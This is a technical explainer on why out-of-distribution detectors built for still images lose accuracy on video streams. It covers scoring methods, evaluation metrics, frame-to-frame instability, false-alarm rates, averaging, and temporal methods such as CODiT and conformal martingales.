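# Out-of-distribution detection in video: why detectors built for still images lose accuracy on streams

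## How out-of-distribution detectors work on images, and what video changes

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when an input differs in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, which learn a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures and assign every new picture to one of them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that a food classifier given a selfie will name a dish. The probability attached to the label gives little warning that the picture is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the average probability of the chosen digit was 91%.

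A detector is an extra calculation that runs alongside the classifier and gives each input one number, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which should be low for in-distribution (ID) inputs and high for OOD inputs. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm so that a person or a cautious fallback can take over. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel named the task and showed how to test for it with existing image collections, by training on one collection, mixing its held-out images with images from another, and checking whether the score tells them apart.

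Video differs from a test set of shuffled photographs. It contains long runs of nearly identical frames, the order of the frames carries information, and the light and weather change. A detector can do well on the photographs and still be of little use on video, for reasons that differ from case to case.

### Two ways for an input to be new

For a driving system trained to recognise cars, buses and pedestrians, a horse on the road is a semantic shift because its class is absent from training. A pedestrian in heavy rain at night is a domain shift, which many papers call covariate shift, because a familiar class has an unfamiliar appearance. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, express the distinction in terms of images X and labels C. Under domain shift, P(X) changes while P(C|X) stays the same; under semantic shift, P(C|X) changes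 while P(X) stays the same. This definition of semantic shift is an idealisation because new classes bring new images, so Yang and colleagues treat a shift in the labels as also shifting the inputs.

The two shifts call for different responses. The detector should raise an alarm for the horse, but the classifier should ideally keep recognising the pedestrian. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. When they counted blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes as ID, every current approach performed much worse. In factory inspection, however, the detector should flag a scratch on a familiar product. No single definition of "out of distribution" fits every application, so each study has to state which differences it counts.

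Many image benchmarks change both the objects and the style of the pictures at once. A common test trains on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, and uses SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the novel data. Wang, Vaze and Han criticise tests that pair ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, with the scene photographs of Places for the same reason. A detector can score well on such tests by picking up style alone, but it could then mistake ordinary changes for novelty on a street camera, where the style changes every evening.

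### Five scores

All five scores below use a trained classifier without retraining it. The classifier turns an image into a feature vector h, a few hundred or thousand numbers that summarise the image's content. Its last layer turns h into one number per class, the logits l₁ … l_C. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). Papers differ on the sign of their scores; here a higher score always means a more novel image.

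The maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the simplest:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

They claimed only that novel inputs tend to get a lower top probability than familiar ones, which is enough to rank inputs. The 91% on noise shows that this probability is not an accurate measure of confidence.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy:

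E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy suggests that an input is novel. In an invented example, picture A has logits 9, 4 and 2 for car, bus and pedestrian, and picture B has 5, 0 and −2. For B, the exponentials of the logits are 148.4, 1 and 0.14, which add up to 149.5.

| | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 9, 4, 2 | 0.992 | −9.01 |
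| Picture B | 5, 0, −2 | 0.992 | −5.01 |

If each of image B's logits is four lower than image A's, softmax gives both images the same probabilities, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. B's energy, however, is exactly four higher. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For familiar inputs, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two partly cancel and their sum loses much of the signal. In their example with real images, a CIFAR-10 picture has a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number has 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

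The Mahalanobis score works on the features and ignores the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of every known class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features spread around their means. The score is the distance to the closest class:

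s(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features hardly vary. The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether features were normally distributed and rejected that assumption at the 5% level.

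Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, giving z, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A nearest-neighbor detector measures the distance between an input's features and those of its kth-nearest training example, and treats the input as novel if that distance is large. "Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The detector has to store the training features and search them for every input, but fast approximate search makes this practical.

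Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from what the last layer throws away. Going from, say, 512 features to ten logits discards most directions in feature space, and some novel inputs are unusual only in those directions. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, first finds the principal space, the few directions along which training features vary most. It then takes the residual r, the part of the new feature vector that lies outside that space. A constant α, the ratio of the average largest logit to the average residual length over training pictures, brings the residual to the scale of a logit. The result acts as the logit of an invented "novel" class, and its softmax probability is the score. For ranking purposes this is equivalent to

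s(x) = α‖r‖ − log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

which is the energy plus a penalty for features of an unfamiliar kind.

### From a score to an alarm

A detector decides whether to reject an input by comparing its score with a threshold. Practitioners usually choose the threshold using only ID data, so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. The detector can still make two kinds of error. It can miss a novelty by accepting an OOD input, which the classifier then gives a label from its list, or it can raise a false alarm by rejecting an ID input. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common.

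AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses at the single threshold where it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 37.94% for Mahalanobis on the same network. However, Mahalanobis missed far fewer of the house numbers (9.24%, against 27.97% for nearest neighbours) and far more of the scene photographs (83.50% against 47.84%).

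The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID as positive, which gives the meaning above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so FPR95 in their benchmark is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR95 and AUROC can also change by very different amounts. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, switching from softmax to energy cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

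AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs caught. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the proportion of OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax detector reached an AUROC of 95% both when separating CIFAR-10 images from scene photographs and when separating news articles on known topics from articles on twelve held-out topics. Its AUPR for OOD inputs was 97% in the photograph test, where they made up 67% of the inputs, and 60% in the news test, where they made up 7.2%.

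Zhang and colleagues tested all five scores under one protocol. They divide novel images into near-OOD, which is harder to detect, and far-OOD, which is easier. They base this division on image content for CIFAR-10 and on how poorly detectors performed for ImageNet. The figures are AUROC percentages.

| Score | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-10, easier | ImageNet, hard | ImageNet, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
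| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |

On the hard ImageNet pictures, the oldest and crudest score outperforms its four successors, and Mahalanobis is not far above chance. ViM leads on the easier ImageNet group, but that group consists of three of the four datasets on which Wang, Li and colleagues first reported its advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. A detector with an AUROC in the seventies on video has therefore not necessarily lost accuracy by moving to video, since detectors can score the same on still images.

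### What image tests take for granted

The standard tests treat inputs as independent draws. The 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, for example, are separate photographs. But a camera filming one street at 25 frames a second records that many frames in less than seven minutes, and a detector that misjudges a parked lorry may misjudge it in every frame.

Conditions also stay the same in image tests, because the in-distribution test images come from the same dataset as the training images. Within a week, a fixed camera's video is affected by dusk, rain and a dirty lens, which are all domain shifts that introduce no new classes.

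The proportion of novel inputs in a benchmark depends on the sizes of the datasets the researchers combined. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests, OOD inputs made up between 48% and 80% of the total. Zhang and colleagues set 45,000 familiar ImageNet pictures against 49,000 novel ones in one test and 5,879 in another. On a real stream, novel inputs can be absent for days, and the base rate then determines how many alarms are worth answering. When novel inputs do appear, they come in episodes. An operator wants to know whether the system caught the episode and how soon, which requires event-level evaluation rather than a share of correctly scored frames.

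Image tests also work only if a single picture shows what is novel. Yang and colleagues limit their survey to such cases and exclude contextual anomalies, which they note are common in time series. In video, a contextual anomaly, or temporal OOD, is an abnormal sequence in which each frame looks normal.

### A neighbouring field with a different target

Video anomaly detection has always worked on streams, but it solves a different problem from OOD detection. It looks for unusual events, whether or not their classes are known. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two photographs of a fight, which is normal in a boxing ring but anomalous among the spectators. Neither photograph shows a new class to a classifier that already recognises fighting. Conversely, pushchairs that pass the camera every morning are not anomalous, but they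 are OOD for a classifier with no pushchair class. Anomaly detection also doesn't need to tell the normal classes apart, whereas an OOD detector normally works beside a classifier that does.

Some anomaly detectors may depend on the anomalies being familiar. Mumcu and colleagues tested methods that use large pretrained models without further training. They compared results on UCF-Crime, which covers many scenes and events such as burglary and arson, with results on StreetScene, which shows a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. One method, VADTree, fell from an AUROC of 85% to 49%. Two methods that had learned what was normal on that street reached 67%, which is still low. Mumcu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the pretrained methods respond to well-known kinds of anomaly. The comparison is small and mixes their own runs with published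 figures. If they are right, though, a high score on a crime dataset may show that a method recognizes known actions, not that it can detect unfamiliar ones as an OOD detector should.

### Three things "image detectors fail on video" can mean

Video systems have two components that image systems lack, optical flow and video networks. Optical flow estimates how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, and can be pictured as a field of small arrows. Software computes it by matching patterns across the two frames, so glare and blur degrade it. It discards most information about appearance, so a red van and a white van on the same path produce much the same arrows. A video network takes a short clip as input instead of a single frame and computes features across both time and the picture. Sitting down and standing up share most of their frames, but a video network can give them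 different features. In *MultiOOD*, a benchmark of more than 85,000 clips, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use one feature extractor for the frames and another for the flow, then join the two feature vectors and pass them to a single classifier. The features and logits have the same form as those from a photograph, so all five scores apply unchanged.

The complaint about image detectors covers three separate problems. The most literal is that when an image network runs frame by frame, its features contain no information about motion, and no score computed from those features can recover it. If the novelty lies in how something moves, the detector needs a different input, either several frames or optical flow, rather than a better scoring formula.

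Image scores can also fail on the features of a video network, even when those features contain motion information. The features of an action class may not follow the Gaussian distribution that the Mahalanobis score assumes, and a score that treats the combined appearance and motion features as a single vector does not check whether the two indicate the same action. This kind of failure is harder to establish, because an unknown action may simply be difficult to detect. To attribute the loss in accuracy to the score, a study must show that another score does better on the same network and clips.

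The threshold can also fail even when the score separates novel from familiar inputs well. Suppose an engineer sets it on independent daytime pictures so that 5% of familiar inputs raise an alarm, and at dusk every score rises by the same amount. The ranking of frames within the dusk footage stays the same, and so does its AUROC, but most of the alarms may now be false. Even without drift, false alarms on 5% of frames could be scattered single frames, which a system can smooth away, or one unbroken hour of alarms. AUROC cannot reveal either problem. The solution is to set and check the threshold on continuous footage from the place where the detector will run, in which neighbouring frames are far from independent.

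## Neighbouring frames: unstable predictions and repeated evidence

A network can give very different outputs for two neighbouring video frames that look almost identical to a person, which makes alarms flicker in an unchanged scene. Averaging over frames can only reduce this flicker so much, because errors can also persist, and a hundred frames in a row may provide little more evidence than a handful.

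### The worst of twenty frames

Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021) measured the instability of image classifiers in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They took one random frame, the anchor, from each of 3,781 videos in two public collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, along with up to ten frames on either side of it. Because a fast pan can make even nearby frames look different, four annotators compared every neighbour with its anchor. They discarded pairs with significant motion, blur or background change, and pairs in which a distinctive feature such as a dog's face showed in only one frame. This left 3,139 anchors, typically with 20 near-copies each, in two test sets called ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

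Their accuracy measure takes the worst frame of each set:

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max over b in S(aᵢ) of L(f(b), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of anchors, S(aᵢ) is the set of frames similar to anchor aᵢ, and L is 1 when the classifier's label f(b) differs from the true label yᵢ and 0 otherwise. This measure is strict, because one wrong frame within about 0.3 seconds of the anchor makes the whole set count as wrong. A classifier that erred independently on 1% of frames would fail about 18% of sets of twenty, so a drop on this measure is not the share of frames that flicker. Gu, Yang and colleagues had used a milder measure in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), the chance that a model labels a neighbour correctly given that it labelled the anchor correctly, and found much smaller losses.

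Shankar and colleagues tested 47 classifiers. The median drop in accuracy from anchor to worst frame was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, in the table below, are standard convolutional networks of the period.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor → worst frame | Drop | YTBB-Robust, anchor → worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5 → 52.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 → 43.8 | 13.2 |
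| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7 | 15.1 | 91.4 → 82.0 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8 → 70.2 | 14.6 | 92.9 → 84.7 | 8.2 |
| CLIP | 95.3 → 89.2 | 6.1 | 95.2 → 88.5 | 6.7 |

The median drop of 10 points looks low. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), lists results for 60 models on YTBB-Robust. Their median drop is about 15 points, and only two models lose less than 10.

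Mislabelled and dissimilar frames explain only part of the loss. After annotators removed them, ResNet-152's accuracy drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust fell from 16.2 to about 14.5 points. Video compression may matter more. When Shankar and colleagues left out one type of compressed frame, the drop fell from 14.6 to 10.2 points. They call this difference modest, although it is nearly a third of the drop, but the subset they tested had only 415 anchors.

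Frames that look alike can also have very different pixel values. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest change at any one pixel averaged 213. Researchers who construct deliberately misleading images usually keep that change below 16. A sharp edge can produce a large difference by moving just one pixel.

These results are dated, and the newest model tested, CLIP, was already the steadiest. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images and matches pictures to class names without further training. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, its error rate rises from 4.7% on anchors to 10.8% on the worst frames, while ResNet-152's rises from 15.2% to 29.8%. CLIP's smaller increase partly reflects its lower starting error rate, since its errors grow by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.0 for ResNet-152.

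More recent evidence is indirect. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, a 2026 study of CLIP and DINOv2, used artificially degraded pictures. Glass blur reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%, and frost reduced the accuracy of a food classifier built on DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images, by 3.3%. Blur is a poor substitute for video, though. Across 24 networks, Gu and colleagues found that stability on video correlated at 0.97 with stability under small shifts of the picture, but at only 0.50 with stability under Gaussian blur. Repeating the worst-frame test on current networks would be much more useful than another blur test.

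### From an unstable label to an unstable score

Shankar and colleagues recorded labels rather than out-of-distribution scores, but their results suggest that a softmax-based score would be unstable too. This score is one minus the probability of the top class. If the probabilities change smoothly as the label switches from "cat" to "dog", the two must be equal at some point, where neither can exceed 0.5. The score there is at least 0.5, which may be far above the detector's threshold if the network is usually confident. In that case, a frame near this point raises an alarm even though the scene contains nothing new. The network's output can also jump from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog" between frames without raising an alarm.

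The detector's decision can change between neighbouring frames even when the predicted label doesn't. Suppose that the threshold is 0.10 and that a car gets logits of 6, 3 and 0 for car, bus and pedestrian, which gives a score of 0.05. In the next frame, a reflection shifts the logits to 5.4, 3.6 and 0. The classifier still predicts "car", but the score rises to 0.145 and the detector raises an alarm. Similar fluctuations can interrupt an alarm on an unknown object for a few frames.

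*Multi-label Video Classification for Underwater Ship Inspection* (2023) reports a case in which the model's confidence was 0.12 on one frame and 0.81 eight frames later, although the two frames barely differed. *AuxAdapt* (2021), a paper on labelling every pixel of a video, uses a measure of uncertainty identical to the softmax OOD score. It describes this uncertainty as a major cause of labels that change between frames, but supports the link with example maps rather than a statistic.

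In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied OOD scores to every pixel in successive frames of driving footage. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of an unknown obstacle's area the detector marked in every frame of a window, then combined this with the same figure for the background. On the SOS dataset, the softmax score had an AUROC of 97% but a consistency of only 13%. On Lost&Found, the figures were 89% and 23%. Using the largest logit as the score raised consistency to 60% on SOS and 52% on Lost&Found.

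This supports the inference but does not quite prove it. A detector that misses the same pixels in every frame also has low consistency, and consistency, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. The energy score had zero consistency on both datasets despite AUROCs of 95% and 86%, which looks more like a badly placed threshold than flicker.

### False alarms by the hour

A camera running at 25 frames a second records 90,000 frames an hour. If a detector's threshold accepts 95% of normal frames, it flags 4,500 frames an hour on a street where nothing new happens. To flag only one an hour, it would have to accept about 99.999%.

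Correlation between frames does not change this expected count. The 4,500 frames could be scattered singly, causing more than one alarm a second, or they could all fall around one misjudged lorry, causing a single alarm that lasts three minutes.

Many systems therefore raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row, as in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), which calls detectors that report every frame "operationally unusable". If frames were independent, requiring three in a row would cut 4,500 alarms an hour to about 11. But the lorry would be flagged in three consecutive frames, so it would still raise an alarm.

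Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, reports a far larger number for anomaly detectors on surveillance footage: a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. An hour contains only 36,000 frames, and random guessing at that setting would flag 32,400 normal frames. The median mostly reflects the study's design, because three quarters of the tests ran a detector on a dataset other than the one it was built on, and AUROC in those tests averaged 50%. Even on the matching dataset the median was 26,406, though Rashidi counts every flagged frame as a separate alarm.

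Counting alarms per hour also makes it possible to calculate how much footage without real events a test needs. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), which studies how to detect covered or tampered cameras, reports no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours. If false alarms occur independently, seeing none in T hours rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/T per hour. The limit here is 0.33 per hour, or nearly eight a day. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take 72 hours without a false alarm. The section on rare events covers the effect of the base rate.

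### What averaging can and cannot remove

The obvious remedy for a jittery score is to average it over the last second. With n independent frames, each with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. Frames are not independent, however. If the correlation between successive scores is ρ and decays geometrically, so that scores k frames apart have correlation ρᵏ, then

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], summed over k = 1 … n − 1

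Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames whose average would vary as little. For 25 frames and ρ = 0.9 the bracket is 12.3, so one second of video is equivalent to 25/12.3, or about two, independent frames. Averaging then reduces the standard deviation to 70% of its single-frame value, compared with 20% for 25 independent frames. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is unchanged, the averaged score still exceeds the threshold about 860 times an hour, whereas with independent frames it would almost never do so.

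The assumed correlation of 0.9 gives one independent score for every 19 frames over a long recording, but footage varies. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of reconstructed video scenes, estimated the corresponding number for frame-by-frame picture quality at about 6 frames in one sequence and 47 in a slower one. OOD scores may behave differently, so engineers have to measure the correlation on their own camera's footage. Assuming geometric decay may also be optimistic. If a parked lorry raises every score by the same amount for an hour, no shorter window removes the error.

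Experiments on neighbouring tasks also show little gain from combining frames. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to predict when a car's laser-scanner system had missed an object. Averaging the system's confidence over four frames gave an AUROC of 42.3%, against 43.6% for a single frame. Both are below chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. Averaging cannot correct a score that ranks inputs the wrong way round. A monitor they trained on the system's internal activations rose from 67.9% with one frame to 69.4% with two and 69.7% with eight. Those frames were half a second apart, so frames at 25 a second would probably add even less.

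In *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy*, Hasan, Hera and colleagues (2026) report that averaging over a video made two convolutional deepfake detectors worse, while a transformer stayed stable. They trained each convolutional network only once, so the comparison is weak.

Averaging also delays detection. Suppose an unknown object raises the score by an amount d, and the threshold lies d/2 above the normal level. A running average over 25 frames rises by d/25 with each new frame and crosses the threshold at the thirteenth, about half a second after the object appears. A car at 50 km/h travels roughly seven metres in that time. An object visible for twelve frames or fewer never triggers the alarm. Change-point methods, which the section on city traffic cameras covers, make this trade-off explicit by limiting the false-alarm rate and then minimising delay, as in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring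 for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026).

Tests on recorded video can hide the delay. *Probe-VAD* (2026), an anomaly detector, smooths each score with a Gaussian weighting over the clips before and after it, but a live monitor does not yet have the later clips. *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports large jumps between the scores of adjacent frames. It smooths the scores with a filter, then rescales them by their minimum and maximum, which nobody knows until the recording ends. Shankar and colleagues likewise point out that smoothing labels works much less well online than on a finished recording.

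### Error bars from whole videos

Correlated frames also make test results look more precise than they are. Researchers often compute a confidence interval by bootstrap. They draw many random samples from the test data, with replacement, recompute the result on each, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of those values. Rashidi sampled single frames, which treats hundreds of near-copies as separate evidence, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

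The remedy is to resample whole videos. *FORTE* (2026), on answering questions about long videos, draws as many videos as the test set contains, keeping every question that belongs to each and counting a video twice if it is drawn twice. The resulting interval covers variation due to which videos were in the test, but not variation between runs of the model. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), with about 27,000 trials, resampling whole videos instead of single trials widened intervals by a factor of up to 2.12. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the most affected result was only as precise as one from about 6,000 independent trials.

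Shankar and colleagues largely avoided the problem of repeated evidence by taking one anchor frame per video. Their 1,109 sets of frames from ImageNet-Vid give confidence intervals of about ±3 percentage points for most models, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

A test on one long recording has no separate videos to resample. The study of reconstructed scenes instead resampled blocks of 15 or 50 consecutive frames, so that each block was longer than the span over which the study had found frames to be correlated. A confidence interval computed this way applies only to that recording, so estimating how a detector will perform on other streets requires footage from other streets.

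## A stuck camera: abnormal sequences made of normal frames

A camera on a moving car can freeze and keep sending the same picture while the road ahead changes. Each copy is an ordinary street scene, so a detector that scores frames one at a time gives every copy the same unremarkable score. Averaging the scores over the last second produces that same score. A detector has to compare frames with one another to find the fault.

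*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) calls this fault "replay" and uses it as an example of temporal OOD. The paper defines a window of frames as temporal OOD if it comes from outside the training distribution but would look normal without the order of its frames, for instance after shuffling. A skidding car fits this definition well, because no single frame shows whether the car is sliding. Replay fits less well, because sixteen identical frames are just as suspicious after shuffling. Detecting a frozen picture therefore requires comparing frames but not knowing their order, so a detector that can do it could still miss a clip that runs backwards.

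### Guessing what happened to a clip

CODiT takes windows of 16 consecutive frames, which last 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second. It applies one of five transformations to each window: leaving the frames unchanged, dropping every second frame to double the speed, reversing the order, shuffling the frames, or reversing only the second half. A video network trained only on normal driving learns to identify the transformation. To do this, it has to learn how normal driving unfolds, such as the way lamp posts look larger as the car approaches them.

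At test time, CODiT applies a random transformation to the new window and measures the network's error as −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct transformation. The error is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and rises to 1.61 when q is 0.2, the equivalent of guessing among five options. Kaur and colleagues expect larger errors on unfamiliar sequences because what the network learned about normal motion may not apply to them.

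When the picture freezes, all five transformations produce the same sixteen copies of one frame, so the network gives the same five probabilities every time. Because those probabilities add up to 1, the average error, −ln q, over the five transformations cannot be lower than ln 5, or 1.61. If the network does much better than guessing on normal windows, its average error must rise on a frozen picture, whatever the picture shows. A single draw can still miss the freeze, because a network that labels every still clip "unchanged" has a small error whenever CODiT draws the transformation that leaves the frames as they are. CODiT therefore repeats the test, 20 times per window in the main experiments.

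### From errors to one p-value

An error of 1.61 means little until one knows how large the errors on normal windows are. CODiT keeps a calibration set of m normal windows that the network did not train on, with errors α₁ … α_m, and turns a new error α into a conformal p-value:

p = (number of calibration errors ≥ α, plus 1) / (m + 1)

A small p-value means that few normal windows have an error at least as large as the new window's. If one of 19 calibration windows does, p is 2/20, or 0.1. In their tests with the driving simulator CARLA, Kaur and colleagues calibrated on one window from each of 13 recordings, so no p-value could fall below 1/14, or 0.071, and a single test could never have raised an alarm at the 5% level.

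Fisher's method combines n p-values into one. It multiplies them to get t and then computes

combined p = t × Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, summed over i = 0 … n − 1

For five p-values of 0.1, t is 0.00001 and −ln t is 11.51. The sum is 1 + 11.51 + 66.27 + 254.33 + 732.03, or about 1,065, and multiplying it by t gives a combined p-value of 0.011. Five mildly unusual results are therefore fairly strong evidence when taken together. Five values of 0.5 combine to 0.73. CODiT raises an alarm when the combined value is below a chosen level ε.

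The calculation is valid only if the p-values are independent. If the five values of 0.1 were copies of one test, the correct combined p-value would still be 0.1. An alarm set to flag 5% of normal windows under the independence assumption would then flag 16% of them, or 25% with 20 copies.

Repeating the prediction also slows the detector. Each prediction takes about 0.003 seconds, so 20 in sequence take 0.06 seconds, longer than the 0.04 seconds between frames at 25 frames a second. A live system would have to run them in parallel or test fewer windows.

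### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

Kaur and colleagues state that CODiT flags a normal window with probability at most ε. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which also makes large errors on the calibration windows and so misses more abnormal windows. It requires the new window and the calibration windows to be independent draws from the same distribution, so a detector calibrated on dry daytime streets has no guarantee at dusk.

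Windows from a live stream don't meet the independence requirement. If the window advances one frame at a time, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames. As with single frames, this correlation doesn't change the expected share of false alarms, but it can group them into long runs.

Reusing a calibration set can also leave a detector with a lasting high rate of false alarms. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence needs a fresh calibration set for every input, which is too slow for live use, so they fix the sets in advance. Suppose a detector uses one p-value, 19 independent calibration windows and an alarm at p ≤ 0.05. It then flags every window whose error exceeds all 19 calibration errors. Averaged over possible calibration sets, it flags 5% of normal windows. But 13.5% of those sets (0.9¹⁹) give a rate above 10%, and a detector using one of them keeps that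 high rate until the set is replaced.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the n p-values as independent because CODiT draws the transformations independently, but all n tests use the same window, and a normal window that happens to be hard to read will tend to raise every error. Twenty draws from five transformations must also include repeats, and reversing the same window twice gives about the same error each time.

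Tests of the false-alarm rate are reassuring but inconclusive. On recordings of real cars, with one calibration window from each of 14 recordings, CODiT's false-alarm rate was far below ε. With about 862 calibration windows, it matched ε on average over five random splits, but the theorem does not apply to those windows because they came from only 34 recordings and included all the overlapping ones. Both tests used five p-values per window, while the main detection results used 20, and repeats are more frequent with 20.

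*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends the method to limit false alarms over a whole recording. The extended method merges the combined p-values of all the sliding windows, for example with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between windows, but in a recording of 1,000 windows, at least one p-value has to fall below 0.00005 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Merging also does not correct for the dependence inside each window's Fisher value.

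More recent work updates the calibration during the stream. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) combines a model that keeps learning with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its margin according to recent errors. It reports high recall and timely warnings even under OOD conditions. Adjusting the margin helps when conditions drift, but it requires finding out later whether earlier predictions were right, and a frozen camera can't provide that information by itself.

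### Adding up evidence from single frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, also use conformal p-values, but they compute them from single images. One version of their detector uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and takes the rebuilding error as the measure of strangeness. Another maps normal pictures close to a central point and measures the distance from that point. It then combines the p-values of the last N frames in a martingale:

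M = ∫ Π (ε pᵢ^(ε−1)) dε, with the product over the N frames and ε running from 0 to 1

Here ε is a variable of integration, not an alarm level. M works like the capital of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small. If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they should be for normal inputs, M averages 1 and has at most a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1,000. A run of small p-values makes M grow quickly.

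In 200 simulated braking episodes, 92 of which had heavier rain than the training data, the distance-based version with N = 10 detected all 92 and raised no false alarms. The average delay was 17.8 frames, or 0.9 seconds. However, Cai and Koutsoukos chose the threshold by searching for settings with a short delay rather than deriving it from the theory. They limit the martingale to a short window because the correlation between successive frames would otherwise make it grow even on normal driving.

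The martingale does not depend on the order of the frames, and a frozen picture only repeats one p-value. If the frozen frame has a p-value of 0.5, ten copies give M = 0.20, which is slight evidence that the frames are normal. Ten copies of 0.1 give about 38, and ten copies of 0.01 give about 180 million, whose natural logarithm, 19, is above the experiment's threshold of 14. The detector would therefore catch a freeze only if the camera stuck on an unusual picture, and the picture would trigger the alarm rather than the freeze itself. In one normal episode, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder rebuilt poorly raised the score until the car had passed it. A camera that froze on the sign would have kept the score high.

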